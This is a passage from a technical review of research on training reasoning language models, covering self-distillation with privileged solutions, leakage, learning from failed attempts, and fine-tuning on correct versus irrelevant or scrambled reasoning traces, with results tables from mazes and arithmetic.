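The result also depends on the stage of training. After 20 of the 100 updates, the solution-informed students were ahead by 1.0 to 1.9 points at all three sizes when tested with thinking mode off. Both kinds of student still scored below the untrained models at that point, so the solution-informed students were ahead only because their scores had dropped less.

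When thinking mode was on for both teacher and student, the untrained model was the right baseline, because a teacher that saw only the problem would have left it unchanged. In this setting, 100 updates of standard self-distillation with the correct solution left the three models 2.4 to 3.3 points below their starting accuracy. The same models had recovered from far more errors when they could read this kind of solution.

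In a small follow-up, Qiu and Agarwal trained the 4B and 8B students on corrections that the self-teacher wrote from the point of an error, keeping only corrections that reached the right answer. The students became better at predicting the corrections for new problems, but after 48 updates they recovered from errors less often than students trained with ordinary self-distillation. The test used only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of the attempts right, so there was little room to improve.

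### Unrelated solutions and wrong answers

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept the student and self-teacher in the same mode and changed only the privileged context. They trained three Qwen3 models and two OLMo-3 models and tested them on four mathematics competitions. The table gives the five models' average accuracy and its change from before training, with a column for each of two limits on the length of the student's training attempts.

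| What the self-teacher reads | Up to 256 tokens (%) | Up to 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 48.6 (−1.0) |
| Solution to another problem | 48.9 (−0.7) | 48.5 (−1.0) |
| Final answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 44.6 (−5.0) |

Each average covers 4,800 attempts, so sampling error in a difference between two rows is at most about one point. The right solution may have a small real advantage over an unrelated one when training attempts are short, but the advantage disappears when they are longer. Each model normally had one training run per condition, so variation between runs adds uncertainty.

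The final answer alone did worst in both columns, worse even than an unrelated solution. This is difficult to explain if the context helps by providing information about the problem, because an unrelated solution provides none. The unrelated solution's effect on the student must come from something more general, such as the style of a worked solution or simply having one in the prompt.

Li, Xue and colleagues then selected problems with whole-number answers and gave the self-teacher either the correct number or a wrong one. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% before training to 39.9% with correct answers and to 40.8% or 42.2% with wrong ones, depending on how the researchers had generated them. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 56.9% or 58.9% with wrong ones. Training had about the same effect on each model whether the answers were correct or wrong.

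The contrast between the two models is a reason to be cautious about results from a single model family. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation (Robert and Qader, 2026), cites evidence that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo. All four students in Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiments were Qwen models. Robert and Qader also note that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three points, and that two rounds of sampling from the same model can differ by as much as 15 points.

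Those experiments found a slight benefit from the final answer, while Li, Xue and colleagues found a substantial loss. The training methods probably account for much of the difference. In Bridged Self-Distillation, the checker determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher adjusts the penalties by at most 10%. In the method that Li, Xue and colleagues tested, the student imitates the self-teacher at every token and receives no other feedback, so a poor context can do much more damage.

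The two papers also disagree about longer traces. Li, Xue and colleagues added the dataset's full reasoning to the worked solution for two of their models. Accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and barely changed for OLMo-3-7B-Think (58.8% to 58.6%). Before training, the longer context moved the self-teacher's predictions furthest from the student's, and the final answer moved them least. Neither context produced a good student, so the size of this shift is a poor predictor of how useful a context will be for training.

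A control without privileged context used the same arrangement as Qiu and Agarwal, with thinking mode on for the self-teacher and off for the student during training. When tested with thinking mode on, the three Qwen3 models averaged 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with a self-teacher that had the solution, and 55.4% with one that had only the problem. About 70% of the gain remained without the solution. Qiu and Agarwal cite two other groups with compatible results. One found that gains remained competitive when the self-teacher read another problem and its solution, and the other that an unrelated solution could outperform the correct one on several benchmarks.

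### How a correct solution can make a worse teacher

One explanation for these results is information leakage, in which the student learns shortcuts that depend on a solution it will not have when it is used. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let x be the problem, y\* the solution and y_t the next token in the student's attempt. Leakage is possible whenever

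I(y_t ; y\* | x, y_<t) > 0,

which means that the solution helps to predict the next token even for someone who already has the problem and everything written so far (y_<t).

Suppose the student cannot tell two kinds of training problem apart at a certain step. The solutions to one kind continue by factoring and the solutions to the other by substitution, and the two are equally common. The self-teacher has read the solution, so it gives the method used there a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The best the student can do without the solution is to give each method 0.5. Its average loss is then

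0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37,

which is exactly the mutual information in this example. No general strategy can reduce it further. The student can reduce it only by memorizing which method goes with which training problem, and that is no help with a new one. According to Li, Shi and colleagues, training therefore tends to help at first, while the student is learning what it can use, and then to do harm as memorization takes over.

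The solution can also change how the self-teacher reasons. A model that already has the answer rarely needs to write "wait" or "maybe" and reconsider, so it gives those words a low probability, and the student learns to stop checking its work. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which privileged context lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models trained to reason at length. In the version of Bridged Self-Distillation without a checker, the average response likewise shrank from 16,800 to 12,500 tokens as the score fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. In Search-E1, the student also made fewer searches after its self-teacher had read the full successful trajectory.

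OLMo-3-7B-Think lost about as much accuracy when the supplied answers were wrong, so leakage of correct solutions cannot fully explain the loss. Telling a model that it has a verified answer may be enough to make its reasoning less careful, whether or not the answer is right.

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will have later. They take the idea from robotics, where one driving study gave an agent the exact layout of the road and trained a second agent, which had only a camera, to imitate it. This worked because the camera image contained what the first agent knew. By this standard, a bare answer is the riskiest context, and a plan or a critique of specific errors is safer. They acknowledge that the evidence for this ranking is incomplete. The ranking fits Li, Xue and colleagues' poor results with answers alone, but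 in Bridged Self-Distillation the outline did slightly worse than the full trace.

### Proposed remedies

Purified OPSD tries to subtract the part of the signal that leaks. Robert and Qader explain that it adds another copy of the model, which is given the reference answer but not the problem. If this copy also gives a token a high probability, the token probably reflects the answer's wording rather than an understanding of the problem, so training gives it less credit.

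Qiu and Agarwal tested this method with thinking mode on for both teacher and student. After 100 updates, the three Qwen3 models were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, whereas standard self-distillation left them 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 55.8% accuracy. With the same loss function, it rose to 58.5% when trained on the purified signal and fell to 52.4% when trained on the ordinary one. The purified signal was better in all three training runs.

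This is the best evidence in the audit that a solution can improve a student. A self-teacher with only the problem could not have changed these models, so the gain must depend on something besides the problem in the context. But it may not depend on the solution's content. The comparison did not include an unrelated solution with the same purification, which is an important control given Li, Xue and colleagues' results.

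DemoPSD instead makes the student follow the self-teacher less closely where the two disagree. Its training target is

target ∝ (teacher probability)^(1 − α) × (student probability)^α,

where α is near 0 when the two sets of probabilities are similar and rises toward a fixed maximum as they diverge. In the factoring example, setting α to 0.5 would give the two methods target probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. On science questions from four fields, Li, Shi and colleagues report that DemoPSD outperformed both GRPO and SDPO, by up to 4.2%.

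However, strong disagreement can also mark a real mistake. When the student wrote 1/5^(m+1) instead of 4/5^(m+1), the predictions of the self-teacher with the full trace disagreed sharply with the student's exactly at the error. DemoPSD would have weakened that correction along with any leakage.

Another approach is to hide parts of the solution. *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) masks different passages in several copies of one solution and trains the student toward the average of the self-teacher's predictions. The average depends less on any single route to the answer. Before training, Liu and colleagues measured how much probability the self-teacher assigned to a different correct solution of the same problem. Masking one copy hardly changed this probability, but averaging over several masked copies raised it substantially.

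Averaged over three Qwen3 models and one OLMo model, accuracy on three competitions was 56.4% before training, 59.0% with standard self-distillation, 61.7% with RLSD and 63.9% with MASS. RLSD, like Bridged Self-Distillation, uses a checker to set the direction of each update and the self-teacher only to set its strength. MASS outperformed RLSD by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four models.

Standard self-distillation improved every model in Liu and colleagues' tests, but it often made models worse in both audits. This difference may be partly due to when each group measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked early and then declined under standard self-distillation, while it kept improving over 250 updates with MASS.

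AR-OPD, a related method, gives the self-teacher only the first half of a trace and uses its predictions as the main target. It then adds 60% of the difference between those predictions and the ones the self-teacher makes when given the full solution. Robert and Qader report that this reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%. They also describe replacing the solution with a list of criteria for a good answer, which preserved more varied reasoning but improved accuracy only modestly.

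Masking and partial traces both rest on the assumption that the remaining text helps because it is about the right problem. Training one student with masked copies of the correct solution and another with masked copies of an unrelated solution would test this.

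## What failed attempts reveal without a successful one

When a model fails every attempt at a problem and there is no worked solution to show a self-teacher, any optimization signal has to come from the failures. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Self-Retrospection Distillation, describe eight failed attempts at one problem by a model that could run code. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without running anything, and a fifth ended after a single failed call. The other three ran code up to the eight-turn limit but used a faulty algorithm. All eight scored zero, so they gave GRPO no learning signal. The traces suggest that five attempts needed to start running code sooner and three needed a different algorithm.

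Learning from failures like these requires recognizing that an answer is wrong without having the correct one, finding the step that caused the failure, and correcting it, which requires knowing what the model should do instead. These are separate tasks, so a method can be good at detecting failures without improving the system.

Many training methods avoid all three. According to *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), some discard groups in which every attempt failed or reassign the attempts to other problems, while others revise the failures using the correct answer. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one exception, RL-ZVP, which builds a training signal from the model's uncertainty at each token. Methods that turn these failures into written advice have gained little from them. The analysis that Rishav and colleagues apply to all-failed inputs accounts for about 4% of ContraPrompt's score, and Hippo's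 notes from all-failed groups raised success on later tasks by only 3.3 points.

### Failures that the model could have avoided

Some failures are bad luck, and another attempt would succeed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how often this is so for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They estimated prefix success rates along each wrong trace, usually from eight completions per point, and computed the best rate still to come:

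V\*(t) = the highest success rate at step t or any later step.

Suppose the success rates at five successive points are 0.5, 0.125, 0.375, 0 and 0. V\* is then 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0. The trace recovered from the dip at the second point, but the attempt was lost by the fourth.

If V\* is 0.1 or less from the start, Subhnil and colleagues call the failure a capability gap. If V\* stays above 0.1 to the end, they call it a near miss. In the remaining failures, the model could have succeeded until a particular step. Capability gaps were the most common kind of failure for both models, and fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable at any point.

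The success rate can fall at a step that contains no mistake, as it did at the valid inequality in the geometry problem. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) gives another example, from a competition problem that Qwen3-4B eventually solved. The success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither fall occurred at the model's arithmetic error. The rate then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct that error. About a third of the 358 traces with at least one such fall still ended in the correct answer.

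These measurements need many extra attempts and a way to check answers. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether the failed trace alone is enough by training probes, small models that take the larger model's internal activity as input. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both model sizes. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random correct trace above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77 for the two sizes. The written trace therefore contained most of the information needed to detect a failure.

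Locating the failure was much harder. No single probe found the step where recovery became impossible more accurately than a simple rule that predicts a late step from the length of the trace. The correctness probe also missed many of the failures with a decisive step, where location matters most. With the larger model, it gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct in 81% of these failures, compared with 47% of near misses.

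### Choosing an intervention from token probabilities

In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) tried to use a failed attempt to choose a remedy without interpreting the attempt's words. They trained small Qwen3 models on worked reasoning and tested them on school mathematics, graduate science questions and predicting program output. After a failure, the system can sample again or change how the model generates text.

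One intervention raises the temperature at a single point in the trace. The others mix the model's raw token scores with those of a reference model, which is the same model before its reasoning training:

mixed score = 0.7 × model's score + 0.3 × reference model's score.

Suppose the model scores a wrong token 1 point above the right one, while the reference model scores the right token 3 points above the wrong one. Mixing their scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 changes the wrong token's lead to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which puts the right token ahead. Changing the temperature cannot reorder the tokens, because it divides every score by the same number. The system can apply the mixture at every token, at one random token, or at one where the two models disagree unusually strongly.

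Islah and colleagues choose among the interventions using three features, averaged over the failed attempts at a problem:

- Spread is the share of tokens that the trained model favoured unusually strongly compared with the reference model. High spread leads to mixing at every token.
- Concentration is the peak of this disagreement divided by its average. High concentration leads to mixing at one detected token.
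- Steerability measures how much a change in temperature would shift the model's probabilities at the peak. High steerability leads to a higher temperature there.

The rule follows whichever feature is highest relative to other failed problems. If none is above average, it mixes the scores at a random token. The aim is to decide between sampling again and intervening, but this rule always intervenes.

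The test covered 1,423 cases, each a problem that one of the models had failed at least once. Some of these problems also had successful attempts, but the features used only the failures. In 528 cases (37.1%), sampling again worked at most half the time and at least one intervention did better by five percentage points or more. On this subset, the rule raised the success rate per attempt from 16.3% to 28.5%, a gain of 12.2 points. On the other 62.9% of cases, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points. The two effects cancel:

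0.371 × 12.2 − 0.629 × 7.2 ≈ 0.

Across all cases, the rule succeeded 37.3% of the time and resampling 37.2%, although the rule used about 1.4 times as much compute.

The 12.2-point gain is also less impressive than it looks, because Islah and colleagues limited the subset to cases where some intervention had already beaten resampling. Almost any way of choosing an intervention should therefore do well there, and their own controls confirm this.

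| How the system chooses an intervention | Gain over sampling again on the 528 cases (points) |
|---|---:|
| Three features | 12.2 |
| Always mix at every token | 12.2 |
| Random numbers in place of the features | 10.5 |
| Random choice among three interventions | 10.2 |
| Best alternative features, without the reference model | 13.8 |

The three features gained only 2.0 points more than a random choice, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6. The researchers also used the outcomes to pick the best match between features and interventions for the random numbers and the alternative features, which favours both. Always mixing at every token did harm in other cases, lowering success over all 1,423 cases by 2.0 points.

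The three features could not identify the best intervention for an individual problem. In the 507 cases where one intervention was clearly better than the rest, a classifier using the features chose correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 50.5% for always choosing to sample again.

The features did somewhat better at describing groups of failures. Three further samples produced a correct answer for 39.6% of the problems in one group and 65.1% in another. But about 80% of the first group came from two models' attempts at the graduate science questions, so the features may partly have reflected the difficulty of that benchmark.

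This approach needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The original features also need the reference model. The alternative features show that a system could choose an intervention without the reference model, but it would still need that model to mix scores.

The paper's full title adds "But Not by Reading Them", and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Islah and colleagues compared mixing at one detected token with having the model explain its failure in words and then revise its answer. For the 4-billion-parameter model on program outputs, mixing rescued 57.1% of 49 failures and the written explanation rescued 22.4%. For the smallest model, the written explanation did better on both program outputs (60.0% against 42.1%) and school mathematics (91.8% against 82.1%). Of the other three comparisons, mixing led in one and two were nearly tied. None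 of the comparisons tested whether a reader of the traces could choose the right intervention.

### Errors in the written steps

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) directly checked the written steps of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a weak model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of the GSM8K test questions on its first attempt. A program extracted every equation from a trace and checked it with algebra software, without using the reference answer.

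Only 32.9% of 1,068 failed attempts at training questions contained a false equation that the program could locate. In the rest, the arithmetic was correct, but the model had usually misunderstood the question or followed a bad plan. In one question, for example, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the answer is $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but nothing in the question justifies multiplying 16 by 3.

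Repairing an attempt usually means keeping the good steps and redoing the rest. Of the failures with a false equation, 51.6% made their error in the first step, which leaves no earlier work to keep. The share of all failures with at least one step before a false equation is therefore

0.329 × (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.16.

Hegde treats 16% as the maximum share of failures with a correct prefix, because even true equations before the error may belong to a bad plan. This limit applies only to errors the equation check can find. If the model had written 16 − 3 = 13 and then 13 × 2 = 26, forgetting the eggs used for baking, both equations would be true and the first would be worth keeping. Some of the other 84% of failures may therefore contain useful work. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a broader test that has the model continue a failed attempt from its last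 valid step. At least one continuation reached the right answer in a substantial share of failures.

Knowing the type of failure helped a little. In one condition, the model retried each problem with worked examples chosen to suit a diagnosis of its first attempt, such as a wrong plan or a calculation error. This recovered 18.5% of the training failures, compared with 15.1% for a retry without the diagnosis. The difference is about 36 problems out of 1,068 and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The examples were the model's own correct solutions to other questions, so the method did not rely on failures alone.

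On the test questions, there was no labelled answer to show which attempts had failed, and a retry could also spoil a correct one. If a detector flags N answers, a share π of which are really wrong, the change in the number of correct answers is

N × (πR − (1 − π)D),

where R is the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs and D is the share of right answers that it damages. Hegde's detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of these but damaged 50 of the 67 correct ones, for a net gain of eight. With these rates, retrying helps only if at least 86% of the flagged answers are wrong. The detector achieved 87.6%.

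A perfect detector with the same number of retries and the same repair rate would gain about 540 × 0.123 ≈ 66 answers, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would gain about as much. But the repair rate had far more room to improve than precision, which was already close to its maximum. These proportions may not hold for current systems, because a stronger model might make more isolated slips and repair them more often.

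Hegde also found a way to detect some bad plans. The program changes one number in the question, repeats the trace's calculation with the new number, and compares the result with the model's answer to the changed question. If the eggs cost $5 instead of $2, the calculation gives 205, but the model answered 450. Of the 847 attempts the program could test this way, 31.6% were correct, compared with 60.6% of those where the two results matched. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because it also occurred in 45.5% of the correct attempts. This test uses what the steps mean, and it caught many failures that the equation check missed. Using it to choose between the first answer and the retry raised accuracy only from 27.8% to 29.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

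### How early a failure becomes visible

Detecting a bad attempt early could save the compute needed to finish it, and may also indicate whether another sample is worthwhile. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that settle on a wrong approach early and models that remain uncertain throughout. A model that has settled tends to repeat its wrong answer, so a majority vote over several attempts would select that answer.

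Thoria and colleagues predicted that uncertainty in an early part of the trace would indicate failure better than uncertainty over the whole trace in the first case, and worse in the second. The prediction held for 20 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The method needs token probabilities from one attempt and no reference model, but it classifies a model's typical failures on a benchmark rather than individual attempts. The researchers also tried six lengths for the early part and used the best, so chance could explain some of the cases where the early part appeared to work better.

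*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) looked for warnings in how the written reasoning was organized. The models had to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false values meets all its conditions. A program labelled each sentence by its role, such as planning, assigning values, checking or backtracking. It computed a warning score from the pattern of roles, without judging whether any sentence was correct.

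| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning (sentences) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 |

These figures do not show how useful the warnings are, because Sourav and Balwani do not report how many correct traces the program also flagged. A program that flagged every trace at the first sentence would score 100%. There is some reason to suspect false alarms. Wrong traces from Llama3-8B averaged about 40 sentences, so a warning 23 sentences before the answer typically came in the first half of the trace, but the score separated right from wrong traces better than chance only near the end.

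On unsatisfiable formulas, early detection mostly failed. The Llama and OLMo models often claimed to have found values that satisfied the formula. The program distinguished these wrong claims from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.91 when it used the whole trace, excluding features that revealed the answer. When it used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance.

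### From a diagnosis to a better prompt

The same traces did help correct many wrong answers. Models that failed on unsatisfiable formulas kept proposing values and checking them, but proving that no values work requires ruling out every case. Sourav and Balwani therefore wrote a prompt that told Llama3-70B to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each and look for contradictions. With this prompt, the model corrected 44 of 52 wrong answers, compared with six after a general request to try again.

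Here the failed traces helped reveal what kind of change was needed, which neither a score nor a warning could have done. But to reach this diagnosis, Sourav and Balwani also compared the wrong traces with correct ones, and they already knew how to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. A model reading only its own failures would have to supply that knowledge itself.

The prompt may also have helped by hinting at the answer. It warned that the formula might be unsatisfiable, and every formula in this test was unsatisfiable. The scoring checked only the final verdict, so a model that became more willing to answer "unsatisfiable" would have improved without finding a valid proof. The model also searched for contradictions more in the new traces, which suggests that its approach changed as well. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how many correct answers it turns wrong.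 Such losses cancelled most of the gain from Hegde's retries.

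## Training on correct, corrupted and irrelevant traces

A model can also learn from traces that nobody has diagnosed. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example texts, each usually a problem followed by a trace and an answer. Models often do better when trained on these texts than on answers alone, which suggests that they learn something from the steps. Experiments that trained models on traces from the wrong problem give the strongest reason to doubt this.

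### Mazes with another maze's trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 maze. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm, which always explores next the open cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the neighbouring cell (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 1 + 1 = 2, so f = 3. Each line of a trace gives a cell, its g and h, and whether A\* has just added it to the list of open cells or finished with it. A program can therefore check every line against the maze.

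Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on mazes and correct paths alone, and another on the A\* traces as well. For a third, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each correct path followed a search of an unrelated maze. They trained on 500,000 mazes of one type and tested on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, but the other two types can have them.

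| Training mazes and text | Wilson (%) | Kruskal (%) | Depth-first (%) | Drunkard's Walk (%) | Random walls (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

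On Wilson mazes, training on irrelevant traces raised accuracy by 73 points over training on paths alone, slightly more than training on correct traces did. When the training mazes had random walls, the model trained on irrelevant traces was more accurate than the model trained on correct traces on all five maze types, and it was again when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from different starting weights. None of the traces it generated was valid for the maze it was solving.

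Irrelevant text could help in at least two ways. It gives the model more computation before it commits to a path, and it provides many more examples of how coordinates and distances behave in a grid. The experiment does not separate these effects.

Training on correct traces may also have a drawback. A model that relies on its own search has to write thousands of tokens accurately, and it often reached the length limit without giving a path. Across all five maze types, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% for the swapped model.

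In a smaller experiment with Wilson mazes, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can learn to ignore traces if they are always irrelevant, but this is harder when some traces contain the path.

### Pretrained models

Most practical training starts from a pretrained language model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned one, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written in English.

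| Training text | Wilson (%) | Kruskal (%) | Depth-first (%) | Drunkard's Walk (%) | Random walls (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with the first experiment, because swapped traces still gave a large gain over the untrained model, which solved about 1% of Wilson mazes. But training on paths alone gave the same gain, and swapped traces added nothing to it on four of the five maze types and half a point on the fifth. Correct traces added 21 points on depth-first mazes, where there was still room to improve, so their content seems to have mattered there. The exception is Drunkard's Walk, where training on paths alone worked best.

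Question-answering results are closer to those of the small maze models. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports fine-tuning small pretrained models on correct final answers, preceded by either correct or incorrect traces with the same structure. Incorrect traces gave the highest answer scores on one dataset and about the same accuracy as correct traces on two others.

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The paper's explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the student model would write. This result is weaker evidence that a trace's meaning is unimportant, because a trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer.

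### Arithmetic that needs the steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on synthetic grade-school problems and found much less benefit from irrelevant traces. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and how many of each organ a manatee has, then asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The program that generates the problems records which quantities each step needs, so it can also check traces.

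The models had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues corrupted some traces by scrambling the tokens in the opening sentences, and swapped others between problems. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
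| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The model reached 81.7% accuracy with irrelevant traces and 87.6% with no trace. Both figures are high because most problems in the first column are short enough to solve without written steps. On problems with seven operations, the model with irrelevant traces solved 82% and the model without traces solved 94%. On problems with 11, they solved 30% and 49%.

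The scrambled traces are better evidence that a trace can be useful without being readable. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, yet the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as without a trace. But the scrambled block still contains the right names and numbers for the problem, though in a form people cannot follow, and the sentences after it are intact.

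Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and arithmetic differ because unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a fixed-size grid, while harder arithmetic needs a longer chain of dependent calculations. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it has to write down an intermediate result, and results from another problem don't help. This would also explain why small experiments with irrelevant traces can make it seem that content never matters.

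### Right answers with invalid traces

Even the arithmetic model trained only on correct traces often wrote invalid ones before right answers.

| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The check is strict. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 could not be parsed, and some of those may have been sound apart from their format. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value. For example, if a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ, a model that adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of to the number of glands still gets the right number of organs per manatee. In 119 more traces, a later multiplication by zero erased the error, which happens more often in this arithmetic than in ordinary word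 problems.

An error that doesn't change the answer to one problem can still lead to wrong answers on others if an optimizer learns from it. An optimizer that treated the first kind of trace as an example of correct reasoning might learn to add manatees to organs, which would fail whenever the two numbers differed.

In the same data, 42% of all traces at 23 operations were valid. Among traces with correct answers, the share was 68%, so the final-answer label is informative, but almost a third of the traces with correct answers were still invalid. The label is more reliable for failures, since 94% of wrong answers followed an invalid trace. In a same-input pair, the "successful" trace may therefore contain mistakes of its own. This problem is likely to be worst on difficult inputs, which are often the ones where a developer most wants to improve performance.

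The maze models show a similar decline. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on Wilson mazes whose traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in this range, 88% of its correct paths followed a valid trace, compared with 52% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

Training on final answers can make traces less valid, because GRPO rewards every token of a successful attempt, including those in invalid steps. After GRPO, the random-wall model trained with correct traces solved 89.1% of random-wall mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. GRPO doesn't always cause this decline, since the Wilson model's traces stayed about as valid as before. GRPO also raised the swapped Wilson model's accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5% without making any of its traces valid.

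These are small models with specialized training, so we can infer little about a current commercial model from their exact rates. The practical lesson is to check the steps separately from the final answer where a program or a reliable judge can do it, as Hippo's judge did when it flagged lucky successes.

### Raters trained with and without traces

Other experiments support training with traces. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to rate text as people do. The human ratings came without reasons, so a reasoning model rated each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the traces and ratings together.

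They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of items. A tau of 1 means the raters order every pair the same way, and 0 means their orderings are unrelated.

| Task | Before training | Ratings only | Traces and ratings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complexity of short stories | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Engagement of short stories | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
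| Average of eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Training with traces improved agreement on seven of the eight tasks, all but engagement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the traces are essential. However, they trained one ratings-only model on all the tasks but a separate model with traces for each task. The ratings-only model also had to answer without writing any reasoning, although its base model was built to reason before answering. Some of the gap may come from these differences. The large gain on story complexity also did not recur with a second base model, whose tau fell from 0.324 to 0.315 after training with traces.

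Matching the human rating is also a weak filter. On a five-point scale, a model guessing uniformly at random has a 1 − (4/5)¹⁶ ≈ 97% chance of matching at least once in 16 tries. So the traces may give plausible reasons for a rating without resembling what the human rater thought.

### Contrastive Reasoning Path Synthesis

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Contrasts*, wrote better training solutions with the help of failed attempts. Their method, Contrastive Reasoning Path Synthesis (CRPS), begins with a tree search in which a 7-billion-parameter model generates several possible next steps and returns more often to the promising ones. It then pairs the shortest correct solution with a weaker one, either wrong or needlessly long. It favours wrong solutions that the search visited often, because these reflect errors the model tends to rate as promising.

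A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, reads both solutions, finds where they diverge and writes a critique. It then writes a new solution that avoids the mistake, and the program keeps the new solution if its final answer is right. In one problem about pegs on a triangular board, the failed attempt counted positions as if the board were rectangular. GPT-5 mini identified this assumption in its critique and started the new solution from the shape of the board.

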